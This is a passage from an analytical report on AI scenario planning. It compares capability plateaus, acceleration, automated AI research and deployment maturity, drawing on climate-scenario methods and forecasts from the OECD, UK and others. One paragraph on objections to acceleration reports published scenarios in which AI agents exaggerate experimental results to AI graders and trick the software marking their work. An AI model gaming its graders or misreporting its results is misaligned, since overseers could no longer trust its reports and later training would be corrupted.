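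Low capability leaves no such room, because without the jump M stays at 0.2 whatever T is. In this model, very capable AI can coexist with immature deployment for years, but weak AI cannot coexist with mature deployment unless something other than capability raises M*. A two-by-two grid would hide this asymmetry.

T is also hard to estimate early on. Suppose the jump raises M* only to 0.4 and T is 2.3 years. Maturity after one year is then 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 in the slow climb towards 0.9. After ten years, it is 0.40 in the fast case and 0.70 in the slow one. Early data could therefore come from organisations that are slow to use excellent agents or from organisations that are quickly catching up with mediocre agents, and these imply very different scenarios for the 2030s.

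The equation can handle capability that keeps rising. If M* goes up at a steady rate, maturity settles into following it T years behind, so with T at eight years the institutions of 2034 would suit the agents of 2026. (M* can't rise forever on a scale that ends at 1.)

Other complications would make the model inaccurate. T might shrink as capability grows, because better agents could write the tests and controls for other agents. Better agents might also need stronger controls, so a jump in capability would immediately make existing arrangements less adequate. After a serious accident, insurers might withdraw their cover, and maturity would fall although capability had not. Many organisations wait for others to go first, so maturity would rise slowly and then quickly, whereas in the model it rises fastest on the first day. If revenue from deployed agents pays for better AI models, C depends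 on M, and a single equation is not enough.

### The climate scenario matrix

Climate researchers have the best-developed method for crossing two axes that affect each other. Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues (2017), in *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas*, trace its design to 2012 proposals by Kriegler and colleagues and by van Vuuren and colleagues. The method uses a matrix. One side lists five social and economic pathways (sustainable development, middle of the road, regional rivalry, inequality and fossil-fuelled development), and the other lists levels of radiative forcing in 2100. Radiative forcing is the warming influence of greenhouse gases and other pollutants, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). A level of 2.6 is consistent with limiting warming to 2°C, and 1.9 with about 1.5°C.

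Pathways and forcing aren't causally independent, since a society that burns more coal emits more carbon dioxide. The researchers separate them by defining each pathway as a description of a society without new climate policy or the effects of climate change. They then use climate policy to connect a pathway to a forcing level. In computer models of the economy, energy and land use, they impose a carbon price and look for a way to meet the forcing target. A filled cell describes what a particular kind of society would have to do to end up with a particular amount of warming.

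When the axes conflict, the models give a higher carbon price or find no solution. Riahi and colleagues report that meeting the 2.6 target requires an average discounted carbon price over the century of about $9 a tonne under sustainable development and $25 under fossil-fuelled development. No model reached the target under regional rivalry, and one failed to reach it under fossil-fuelled development.

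For the stricter 1.9 target, Rogelj, Popp and colleagues, in *Scenarios towards limiting global-mean temperature increase below 1.5°C*, list how many models succeeded and what stopped the others:

| Pathway | Models that reached 1.9 W/m² | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable development | 6 of 6 | None that stopped a model |
| Middle of the road | 4 of 6 | Fragmented climate policy until 2040, slow change in energy systems |
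| Regional rivalry | 0 of 1 (three more had already failed at 2.6) | High population growth, little cooperation, fragmented policy until 2050 |
| Inequality | 1 of 3 | Deforestation that is hard to control, many people left behind |
| Fossil-fuelled development | 2 of 4 | High energy use, heavy reliance on removing carbon dioxide |

Some of these failures were near misses. In the middle-of-the-road scenario, one model reached 2.15 W/m² with a carbon tax that rose to about $1,000 a tonne in 2100, which counts as infeasible because the target was 1.9. In most of the other models, "infeasible" means the software found no solution under the given assumptions. Riahi et al. and Rogelj et al. both warn that this does not mean the target is impossible in the real world.

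The empty cell is also partly a result of the researchers' assumptions. Riahi and colleagues matched each pathway with policy assumptions chosen mainly to reinforce its difficulties, and gave regional rivalry late and patchy climate policy, which is reasonable for a world of rivals.

The top of the matrix has a gap too. Without climate policy, only the fossil-fuelled development pathway reached 8.5 W/m². Its people are rich and well educated, and can adapt relatively easily. The original set therefore had no scenario that combined extreme warming with a poor and divided world, and Riahi and colleagues suggest adding one. An AI scenario set would have the same gap if its most capable systems appeared only in countries with excellent institutions.

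By 2020 researchers had used the pathways in more than 1,370 analyses. *Achievements and needs for the climate change scenario framework* (2020) concludes that the framework largely meets immediate needs, with some mixed successes. The Centre for Future Generations names the pathways among the inspirations for its AI scenarios.

AI scenario designers could borrow more of the method. They could describe several paths for institutions without assuming a particular level of AI capability, combine them with several capability paths, and work out what laws, spending or training each combination would require. High institutional maturity with modest capability might then prove expensive rather than impossible. Designers could also publish a reason for every empty cell, including near misses.

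The climate matrix's calculations are harder to reuse for AI. Forcing has a physical unit, and six models could compute what it would take to reach a given level. Capability has no comparable unit, and there is no similarly established group of models for estimating adoption from capability and institutions, so experts would have to fill most cells by judgement. The climate matrix also treats forcing as a product of society and its policies, whereas AI planners mostly want to know how capability will affect society. Climate researchers could leave the effects of warming out of their pathways and add them later, but a set of AI scenarios that left out AI's effects on institutions would omit much of what it was meant to study.

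The cells in an AI scenario matrix also need dates, because a combination may be possible for only a few years, whereas the climate matrix uses forcing in 2100 throughout. In the adjustment model with T at eight years, maturity is about 0.5 in year four and 0.84 by year twenty. If capability jumped in 2026, the combination of highly capable AI and a maturity of about 0.5 would belong in a set of scenarios for 2030 and probably not in one for 2046.

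## Slowdowns and plateaus in the capability path

In the adjustment model, capability jumps once and then stays constant while organisations adapt. Several scenario sets include a future like this, or at least one with slow progress, but the progress they describe as slow varies widely. The best systems of 2030 resemble those of 2025 in one set's slow scenario and write nearly all code in another's.

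### The OECD's four classes

The fullest description comes from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in February 2026. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) sort the possible paths into four classes, depending on whether progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Using evidence up to October 2025, they judge all four plausible but give no probabilities. Capability is their only axis, so adoption and jobs appear only as background.

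Each class is described using the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which are still in beta. The indicators are nine scales from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning roughly human level. The OECD's first scores, published in mid-2025, covered the systems of late 2024.

| Indicator | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
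| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition here means checking one's own reasoning and knowing what one doesn't know. The scales are coarse. In the slow scenario, five of the nine abilities improve by less than a full level, so their scores don't change.

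Hobbs and colleagues also extrapolate the 50% time horizon. For software, they start from 137 minutes, with a doubling every seven months. In the stall scenario, the horizon doubles once more and stops at about 4 hours. In the slow scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, so the fourth takes 15 months, and the horizon reaches 2 days by mid-2030. By that date it reaches 24 days if the doubling time stays at seven months, and more than a month if each doubling is 10% quicker than the one before. These are 24-hour days, since the calculation counts a month as 43,830 minutes. Two days is at least 48 hours of work, or six eight-hour working days, and 24 days is 72 working days.

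In the stall scenario, AI systems in 2030 handle short, clearly scoped tasks and need detailed prompts, context and review from people. They know a great deal but still make things up. They can do some university-level mathematics, but they lose track of longer tasks and remember by keeping something like notes. Robots manage only simple tasks in controlled settings, unless engineers train them extensively for a specific harder task. People continue to adopt the existing systems and build applications with them. Hobbs and colleagues don't say how far this goes by 2030, although that is the detail most relevant to whether deployment can advance without capability.

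In the slow scenario, AI systems usually answer factual questions reliably. They do researcher-level structured reasoning in mathematics and science, and they carry out computer tasks that would take a person hours or days. People still define the tasks and review important decisions. The systems remain poor at learning new skills after release. Robots do more complicated jobs but still work mostly in places like laboratories and warehouses.

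Each of these two scenarios has two variants, which change one or two scores:

- "AI as a Narrow Tool" is a stall in which problem solving rises to 3, but only in areas such as coding and mathematics.
- "Simple AI Agents" is a stall in which metacognition rises to 3, because developers get better at drawing out what existing models can already do.
- "Simple Robots" is a slowdown in which both physical scores rise to 3.
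- "Socially-Limited AI" is a slowdown in which social interaction stays at 2.

The second variant makes it hard to separate capability from engineering. If developers use better training and tools to make the same language model a more dependable agent, a planner could count the improvement as a small rise in capability or as better engineering during a plateau. Hobbs and colleagues count it as capability.

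For comparison, AI systems in the "continues" class carry out month-long professional projects on a computer within limits that people set. In the "accelerates" class, they match or surpass people at cognitive work, and robots are nearly as capable as people. In one variant of this class, robots reach human level, and in another, AI systems become superintelligent.

### Slow progress in the other sets

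The two slow scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's 2026 set, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", have the lowest capability score, but that score corresponds to much more capable AI than a plateau in the OECD's sense. In both, AI outperforms experts in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as software and cybersecurity, and groups of agents plan, delegate and check one another's work. People remain better at open-ended tasks, negotiation and strategy, and still have to step in occasionally.

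The office's dates don't fit this description very well. In the narrative, progress slows only after 2028, yet the systems of 2030 complete tasks that would take an experienced person days. The office puts the time horizon at 12 hours in February 2026 and cites a doubling time of about seven months. On that trend, the horizon would reach around 117 hours, or three working weeks, by the start of 2028. With the four-month doubling time of recent estimates, it would reach about sixteen weeks. The office may mean tasks that AI completes reliably, rather than half the time, which would lower these figures considerably. Otherwise, the slowdown has to begin earlier than it does in the narrative.

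The Government Office for Science's older set of scenarios included a gloomier one, "AI Disappoints". In the office's summary, capabilities have improved only "somewhat since the early 2020s", investors are looking for the next big development, and uptake is mixed. When the office replaced it with "Slow Burn", it explained that AI was now unlikely to disappoint conclusively. It also cut the adoption score from 2 to 1, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The score is relative to current use, which had grown a lot by 2026, and 1 now marks the lowest level the office considers plausible for 2030. The cut therefore doesn't mean that the office now expects fewer people to use AI in such a world.

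The "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations could follow considerable AI progress. Its true-or-false parameters have the same values whether AI stopped improving in 2025 or improved for years and stopped just short of a threshold such as automated AI research.

### Causes of a plateau, and what they do to deployment

A planner who wants a scenario in which capability stops growing while deployment continues needs a cause that has little effect on deployment. The OECD and British papers suggest several reasons capability might stop growing, which differ a lot in how much they would also affect deployment.

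| Cause | Scenarios | Would it also hold back deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models and more reasoning training stop bringing gains | OECD stall and slowdown, "Slow Burn" | Not directly, though existing faults remain |
| Shortage of good training data | OECD stall and slowdown, "Slow Burn" | Mostly in specialised work |
| Shortage of chips or power | OECD stall and slowdown, "Slow Burn" | Yes, if it limits running models as well as training them |
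| Fall in investment | OECD stall and slowdown | Yes at first, perhaps less later |
| War or disrupted supply chains | "Open Frontier" | Yes, especially for the largest models |
| Public caution or government policy | OECD stall and slowdown | Yes, if people or laws also restrict use |

The first cause, a technical limit, separates capability growth most cleanly from the other axes. If bigger training runs stopped producing more capable models, every existing model would still work, and companies could keep improving the software and procedures around it. Hobbs and colleagues explicitly allow that a technical limit could coincide with high investment and broad public acceptance.

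A data shortage can be separated from the other axes almost as easily, but "Slow Burn" complicates this because its shortage is of good data about many specialised work tasks. If a hospital has few usable records of how its staff schedule operations, it can't supply a laboratory with training data, and it will also struggle to test whether an agent schedules them properly, so the shortage slows both training and testing.

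A shortage of chips affects training and use differently. In "Slow Burn", a lack of computing power slows the development of better models but does not limit adoption, which is possible because adoption is low. If companies wanted to run agents all day in every department, they might need the chips that are free in "Slow Burn". In "Open Frontier", businesses instead switch to open models that need less computing power, so the shortage mainly limits the use of the most advanced systems.

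A market crash would hurt both capability growth and deployment at first. In "Slow Burn", credit and business investment contract after a crash in 2028, and many start-ups collapse. By 2030 the remaining developers put more effort into turning existing models into products, and they compete on price. So a crash could slow deployment for a couple of years and then help it. "AI Disappoints" reverses the causation. Investors lose interest because a technical limit has slowed progress, and the lack of money then makes the slowdown last longer.

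Policy can slow either deployment or capability growth. A law against using AI in hospitals would slow deployment directly, whereas a limit on large training runs, or a voluntary pause by AI labs, could slow capability growth while leaving existing models in use.

Most of the reasons for low adoption in "Slow Burn" are separate from the reasons for slow progress. The office lists public opposition, legal liability, unreliable systems and organisations that struggle to adapt. Only unreliability follows fairly directly from weak capability, and engineers can help reduce it. In "Open Frontier", where capability is just as low, adoption scores 3. The office compares the pace of deployment in "Slow Burn" to the spread of electricity in the early twentieth century, and in "Open Frontier" to internet adoption in the early twenty-first. The contrast is weak evidence about what causes the difference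 in adoption, because access to models, security and the state of the world also differ between the two scenarios.

### How the descriptions age

A scenario of no progress depends on its starting date, which soon becomes outdated in AI. On the OECD's numbers, the software time horizon should have been about four hours in February 2026, six months after GPT-5. This holds for all four scenario classes, which hardly differ in the first few months. The Government Office for Science gives a measured value of 12 hours for that month. The no-progress scenario's ceiling for 2030 was therefore already about a third of the measured value in the month the OECD's scenarios came out.

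The choice of starting point alone can't explain so wide a gap. One annex to the OECD paper puts GPT-5's horizon at 217 minutes instead of 137, probably because someone misread 2 hours 17 minutes. Even with the larger number, a single doubling would give a ceiling of just over seven hours.

Broader measures also contradict the stall. On Epoch AI's index, the best model of September 2026 is 16 points above GPT-5. A plateau scenario written now would have to start from the systems of late 2026. Some details of the old description would still apply, including weak learning after release and clumsy robots, which the Government Office for Science still listed as limitations in June 2026.

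The OECD's slow scenario gives a software time horizon of at least 48 hours for mid-2030, a level AI may reach years earlier. METR's estimate for the best model in May 2026 was at least 16 hours. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would pass 48 hours around the end of 2026. METR has since changed its tasks, so nobody can check this properly.

Reliability has improved less than test scores. In the slow scenario, AI is often about as reliable as people on many tasks by 2030. The agents that OpenAI and Epoch AI tried on their own work in 2026 fell short of that. AI may have reached the scenario's 2030 test scores about three years early, but without the dependability that was supposed to come with them. Scenario authors who update only the capability figures will therefore tend to assume that the rest of the world changes too fast.

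The British slow scenarios have held up better, partly because they are newer and partly because they assume more capable systems. Those systems can learn a little while in use and do well-scoped work as reliably as a competent human assistant. Late-2026 systems have not reached that level.

### Is a slowdown likely?

The main argument for a slowdown is that recent progress has needed inputs that cannot keep growing at the same rate. Hobbs and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010, and that the cost of this computing power rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. They cite a 2024 estimate that this growth can continue until about 2030, when electricity starts to limit it. A single training run might then draw about 6 gigawatts, compared with around 20 for all American data centres at the time of the estimate.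 Shortages of chips and data could begin at about the same time or slightly later.

The Government Office for Science adds that public text written by people may run out before 2030. It also cites 2025 research that attributes much of the growth in time horizons to growth in computing power, so time horizons would grow more slowly if computing power did. Another study it cites suggests that if new models take longer to develop, investors will wait longer for returns and may invest less, which could also slow progress.

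One of these limits was expected to take effect by now. Developers had been increasing the computing power for reasoning training (rewarding a model for working through problems to correct answers) about tenfold a year. According to an estimate in the OECD paper, that could last only until about 2026. By then reasoning training would use most of the available computing power, so its share could no longer rise much and its growth would slow to that of the total, fourfold a year.

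Neither Epoch AI's index up to September 2026 nor METR's update that November shows a slowdown. The estimate could still be right, because better training methods may have offset slower growth in computing power, and the effect might take a year to appear in released models. But anyone who forecasts a slowdown has to explain why it hasn't appeared yet.

A full plateau is harder to get than a slowdown because several sources of progress would have to fail together. The OECD paper cites an estimate that better algorithms supplied 5% to 40% of the gains in language models between 2012 and 2023, with larger models and more data and computing power supplying the rest. If those shares held today and scaling stopped completely, progress on Epoch AI's index would fall from 14 points a year to between 0.7 and 5.6. The low end is practically a plateau, but at the high end the index would still gain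 more than 20 points in four years. The estimate is based on next-word prediction, so it may not apply to agents. Algorithmic progress may also depend on scaling, since some of the best ideas seem to help only in very large models. Researchers disagree about how strong that dependence is.

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, who mostly expected 2030 to look like the slow or continuing scenario, though some thought a stall was plausible. The interviews took place before the 2026 results, and what was described as "slow" then now corresponds to a faster path than any of the experts may have meant. A slowdown beginning around 2028 to 2030, when the supply limits are due, seems more plausible than a plateau starting now. Hobbs and colleagues point out that their scenario classes can follow one another, for instance rapid progress until 2027 and then a plateau. For scenario design,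 the level at which progress stops could matter more than whether it stops before 2030.

### A plateau as a test of deployment maturity

While capability keeps rising, it is hard to tell why agents get better at real work. A company may have improved its controls, or the latest model may make fewer mistakes. In a plateau, models stop improving, so if serious errors kept falling and insurers began to offer cover for agents, the improvement would have to come from the surrounding software, the organisations and the rules.

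A rise in maturity during a capability plateau would show that maturity can grow without new capability, but organisations might still be catching up with earlier capability gains. In the adjustment model, maturity keeps rising for years after a single jump in capability and then levels off. If real organisations followed that pattern, planners could treat maturity as a separate axis for several years but not indefinitely. If maturity kept rising because engineers found new ways to make the same model safe and useful, the limit on maturity would also rise, and maturity would be more independent of capability.

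A plateau caused by a technical limit on training would be a much fairer test than one caused by a market crash or a war, when slow deployment might only mean that companies had no money or no chips. Researchers would need to measure capability with a fixed harness. Otherwise better tools and checks would raise the test scores, and engineering progress would look like the end of the plateau. The Government Office for Science expects something like this even in slow futures, where new ways of building AI into products still bring gains in capability.

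Companies can try a small version of the test without waiting for capability growth to stop across the field. The wholesaler from the earlier example could keep its invoice agent on one model version for two years and record changes in the agent's error rate, the clerks' checking time and the agent's permissions. If several hundred firms did the same, the results would give a decent idea of how much engineering and reorganisation can achieve with a fixed model. The firms would learn less about laws and insurance, because regulators and insurers react to the newest models regardless of which version a firm runs.

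## Acceleration and jumps in capability

Fast progress may leave organisations too little time to adjust, which is the opposite of the problem a plateau creates. In the adjustment model with T at one year, deployment maturity covers 63% of the distance to its new level in a year, but only 8% in a month. Scenario authors therefore need to decide how quickly capability rises and what form the rise takes. Writers on AI use "discontinuity" to mean a jump above the earlier trend, an acceleration, or a threshold effect. In a threshold effect, something else changes abruptly once smoothly rising capability passes a certain level, as when a firm stops checking its agent's work. Growth may return to its old rate after a jump, and an acceleration can happen without any single model standing out.

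Strictly speaking, only a jump in capability is a discontinuity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from a fast but continuous one. It argues that AI safety researchers who seemed to have abandoned their old assumptions had mostly just become less confident that takeoff would be discontinuous.

Acceleration can mean a single step up to a faster steady rate, or a rate that keeps rising. *Jolting Technologies* (2025) counts only growth whose rate is itself accelerating. This excludes C(t) = t·e^(kt), which eventually exceeds the ordinary exponential e^(kt) but has a growth rate, k + 1/t, that falls over time. In AI, a change in training methods could produce a single step, while AI systems that improve AI systems could make the rate keep rising.

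### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical case studies last updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation, which amounts to this:

jump in years = (new value − previous value) / earlier progress per year − years since the previous value

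Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. If a series stays flat for a century and then returns to its earlier trend all at once, the jump is zero, because the new value arrived no earlier than the trend predicted.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found jumps of at least ten years of progress in 20 of them. Ten events produced clear jumps of more than a century. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat these figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. Neither AI case had a jump of more than ten years. The two cases were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet, the 2012 system that made neural networks the standard approach to image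 recognition.

Whether a development counts as a jump depends on the measure and on the assumed shape of the trend. Nuclear weapons were a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in explosive energy per unit of weight, but they did not clearly improve the energy available for a given cost. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early on a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising. Someone who expects acceleration will therefore see fewer jumps in the same data.

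A jump can also mark the start of an acceleration. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 beat the airspeed record by 19 years' worth of progress, and the record's average growth rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year. AI Impacts generally waits for two discontinuities in a row before it assumes a faster trend. Similarly, after one surprisingly good AI model, a planner can't yet tell whether the next one will be as far ahead.

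Ten years of progress is too coarse a threshold for identifying jumps in AI scenarios. At the recent rate, ten years of progress on Epoch AI's capability index would be 140 points, while the rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was 36. Months are a better unit, although the size of a jump still depends on the trend used as a baseline. Suppose the time horizon went from 12 hours to 96 in six months, which is three doublings. If doublings normally take four months, that is 12 months of progress in six, or a jump of six months. If they normally take seven, it is 21 months of progress, or a jump of 15 months.

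### AI that speeds up AI research

Most fast scenarios rely on AI systems doing some of the work of developing AI, so that better systems arrive sooner and do more of that work. The Government Office for Science describes this as a feedback loop in which each generation of agents helps train the next, and each cycle is shorter than the last.

The loop does not automatically sustain itself, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Suppose AI already does all the research, and progress comes in doublings of its research ability. Each doubling speeds up the work, but the next one takes more work. The time between doublings shrinks only if research speed grows by a larger factor than the work required. In each of the invented examples below, the first doubling takes 12 months.

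| Work for each doubling, relative to the last | Gain in research speed from each doubling | Months taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 times | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| 2 times | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 12, 12.9, 13.8, 14.8 |

In the top row, any number of doublings would fit into 48 months, so the model must break down when progress reaches some physical limit. In the bottom row, ideas are as easy to find as in the top row, but something else, such as a shortage of chips, limits how much faster research can go. AI still does all the research and capability still rises, but progress slows.

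*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains the full narratives of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. In the "Take-off" scenario, agents have doubled the pace of algorithmic development by mid-2026, but overall innovation is only 1.5 times as fast because companies don't have enough computing power to run more experiments at once.

Suppose a research project takes twelve weeks, with eight spent on thinking and coding and four on waiting for experiments to run. If agents do the thinking and coding twice as fast, the project takes eight weeks instead of twelve, a speed-up of 1.5 times. If they do it instantly, the project still takes four weeks, so it can't go more than three times as fast without more chips or fewer experiments. The Centre for Future Generations counts AI research as automated at the same threefold speed-up.

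In the "Take-off" narrative, the agents exceed this limit because they have better judgement. The companies train them on detailed records of past research until they can predict which ideas will work. If this judgement let them skip half the experiments in the hypothetical project, the maximum speed-up would rise from three to six. The scenario therefore depends at least as much on research judgement as on fast coding.

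The British scenarios differ in how much automating AI research speeds up progress. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", agents automate a large proportion of AI research, but returns diminish as computing power and good data run short. In "Take-Off", automated research sets off rapid improvement. The difference may be whether agents can automate the last part of the research. The Government Office for Science expects full automation to require original insights and skill at tasks whose results are hard to check. Without these, it says, decision-making would probably limit the pace of a highly automated laboratory.

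### How the fast scenarios differ

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known fast scenario. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. AI automates coding, then AI research, and then becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

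| Stage | Kokotajlo and colleagues | "Take-off", Özcan and colleagues | "Take-Off", Government Office for Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do complex software engineering | March 2027 | February 2026 | No date |
| AI does nearly all AI research | September 2027 | Summer 2028 | No date |
| AI surpasses experts at nearly everything | End of 2027 | About January 2029 | 2029 |

*AI 2027* fits all three stages into about nine months, while the Centre for Future Generations' story spreads them over almost three years. The British scenario describes where capability ends up but gives little detail on how quickly it gets there. A policymaker could use it to consider what to do about superhuman AI in 2030, but not to estimate how much warning to expect.

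The Centre for Future Generations' projections support a somewhat slower story than its narrative tells. In the narrative, the computing power for training grows more than fivefold a year and passes 10^29 operations by the summer of 2028. The projections for the same scenario use a yearly growth factor of 3.5 and reduce it over time. Even without the reduction, the largest training run would grow from 4.6 × 10^26 operations in 2024 to about 7 × 10^28 in 2028.

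Politics can interrupt the loop too. In the centre's "Arms Race" scenario, projections show the United States reaching superhuman AI before 2029, but a war or a nuclear standoff over Taiwan intervenes. In one ending of "Diplomacy", a company in 2031 has enough computing power to run tens of thousands of research agents, each working at about fifty times human speed, but an agreement between the United States and China stops it from deploying them.

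A jump in capability doesn't require automated research. In the centre's "Plateau" scenario, the leading company gambles in 2027 on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending, the gains are modest and investors pull out. In the other, the new agent works reliably for much longer stretches, and a rival matches it within four months. Scenario authors can therefore combine a jump with years of otherwise slow progress.

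The Centre for Future Generations considered including "Discontinuous take-off" as a parameter, defining it as a developer going from 50% automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. It left this out of its final nine parameters because it classed the leap as an upstream driver that "mostly leads to a higher chance of misalignment". Even its "Take-off" scenario is slower, with about half a year between nearly full automation and superintelligent agents.

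That reasoning leaves out time, which matters to anyone planning for deployment. With an adjustment time of one year, institutions would cover 39% of the distance to their new level in half a year, but only 8% in a month. The leap would also make some sensible preparations ineffective. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise their longer timelines if AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. If superintelligence followed less than a month after the halfway point, that trigger would come too late for most laws or training programmes. Takeoff speed therefore deserves an axis in a scenario set about institutions, even if it adds little to one about alignment.

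A fast scenario can have more capable AI but less adoption than another scenario. In the British set, "Take-Off" scores 5 for capability and 4 for adoption, while "Transformation Economy" scores 3 and 5. One likely reason is that the American government controls the best systems in "Take-Off", and the public gets models about six months behind them, which is a large gap during rapid progress.

### What the data show so far

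Epoch AI's index shows one clear acceleration. After April 2024, the top score's annual growth rose by about 90%, from roughly 8 points to 15, and the pace has been steady since.

The timing fits a change in training methods. According to the Government Office for Science, progress until mid-2024 came mainly from using more data and computing power in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. Since then, the largest gains have come from later stages, including reasoning training. If AI-driven research had been the main cause, the growth rate should have kept rising as the agents improved.

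AI may be contributing to research even if the pace is steady, because its contribution may be offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, as in the middle row of the table of doublings. The index also has no natural unit, so the value of the work a model can do could be accelerating even while the index rises in a straight line.

The time horizon shows a similar trend, though its recent course is less certain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are longer, such as the 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Part of the difference may come from METR's correction in March, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. These figures could also miss an acceleration later in 2026, because the best models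 had by then become too capable for METR's old tasks to measure well.

Scores rose much more sharply on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra also scored 99.9% in a different harness, but the foundation's like-for-like figure is 62.7%.

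Measured in years of progress, this is a small jump or none at all. Astra's result came about three months earlier than a straight line through the March and July scores would predict. It came slightly later than an exponential curve through the same two points would predict, because the score rose sixtyfold from March to July and then only doubled. Two points are barely enough to establish a trend, and a score that can't exceed 100% will not follow either the line or the curve for long.

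A composite index can stay on trend during such a rise because scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve as capability grows. At its recent pace, Epoch AI's index rises 7 points in six months. Suppose that each point multiplies a model's odds of success on some benchmark by 2.3, and that the score starts at 0.5%. The score would reach 2.6% after two points, 12% after four, 43% after six and 63% after seven. Epoch AI did not estimate this curve, but the example shows that ordinary progress can produce a rise like the one on ARC-AGI-3.

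New benchmarks are especially prone to this because their designers look for tasks that current models fail. Scores start near the bottom of the curve, and developers then have a reason to work on those tasks. An index can also hide a jump. If models suddenly became much better at finding security flaws, an average over dozens of benchmarks would barely move, but banks and hospitals would notice quickly.

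*AI 2027* offers another test because its predictions are dated. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was very roughly 65% as fast as predicted, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track. At that pace, the scenario's end-of-2027 events would happen around mid-2029, close to the dates in the British and European fast scenarios.

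That grade covers only 2025, before AI was supposed to contribute much to research, so it is little evidence about the loop itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later. For Kokotajlo's renewed forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027 to come true, progress would have to speed up considerably from its 2025 pace.

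### Objections to self-sustaining acceleration

The shortage of chips is probably the strongest objection to expecting acceleration, because it applies however capable AIs become at research. AI agents need chips to think as well as to run experiments, so running a million of them would take up many of the available chips. People who expect acceleration can reply that better researchers learn more from each experiment and design algorithms that need less computing power. The disagreement then depends on how good the AIs' research judgement is, and on that question METR's November 2026 tests favour the sceptics for now.

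Mistakes can also feed back into the loop. In Özcan and colleagues' "Take-off" scenario, agents start to exaggerate their experimental results, and AI graders reward the flattering reports, which then influence the training of later models. Capability still grows rapidly. In their "Plateau" scenario, agents learn to trick the software that marks their work, which helps to bring progress to a halt. Both outcomes seem possible, but Özcan and colleagues don't explain why much the same fault helps to stop progress in only one of them. The fault is probably easier to contain in fields where a computer can check the answer, but in much of AI research it can't.

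These objections make a leap in under a month look unlikely, since it would have to overcome the limits on chips, data and judgement almost at once. They are weaker against an acceleration that takes several years, because companies can build more data centres and agents can develop better judgement in that time. A scenario set in the early 2030s should include the slower version. The faster leap is more useful as a stress test for emergency plans.

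### How smooth progress can produce a jump in use

AI use can jump even when capability improves gradually, partly because some jobs are long. Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the whole job 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes the job 90% of the time. The error rate per step may have fallen slowly for years, but the agent has gone from mostly failing to mostly succeeding.

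The cost of checking creates a sharper threshold. Suppose a firm like the wholesaler spends £2 on having a clerk check each invoice, and a serious mistake costs £1,000. If the clerk catches every mistake, checking is worthwhile as long as the agent makes more than one serious mistake in 500 invoices. Suppose the error rate halves every year:

| Year | Serious errors | Expected cost per unchecked invoice | Cheaper option |
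|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 50 | £20.00 | Check |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | £10.00 | Check |
| 2 | 1 in 200 | £5.00 | Check |
| 3 | 1 in 400 | £2.50 | Check |
| 4 | 1 in 800 | £1.25 | Don't check |

For three years, the agent gets steadily better and the clerks check every invoice. In the fourth year, the firm can stop checking altogether. Someone who looked only at the agent's autonomy would see a jump, even though the error rate falls no faster that year than in any other.

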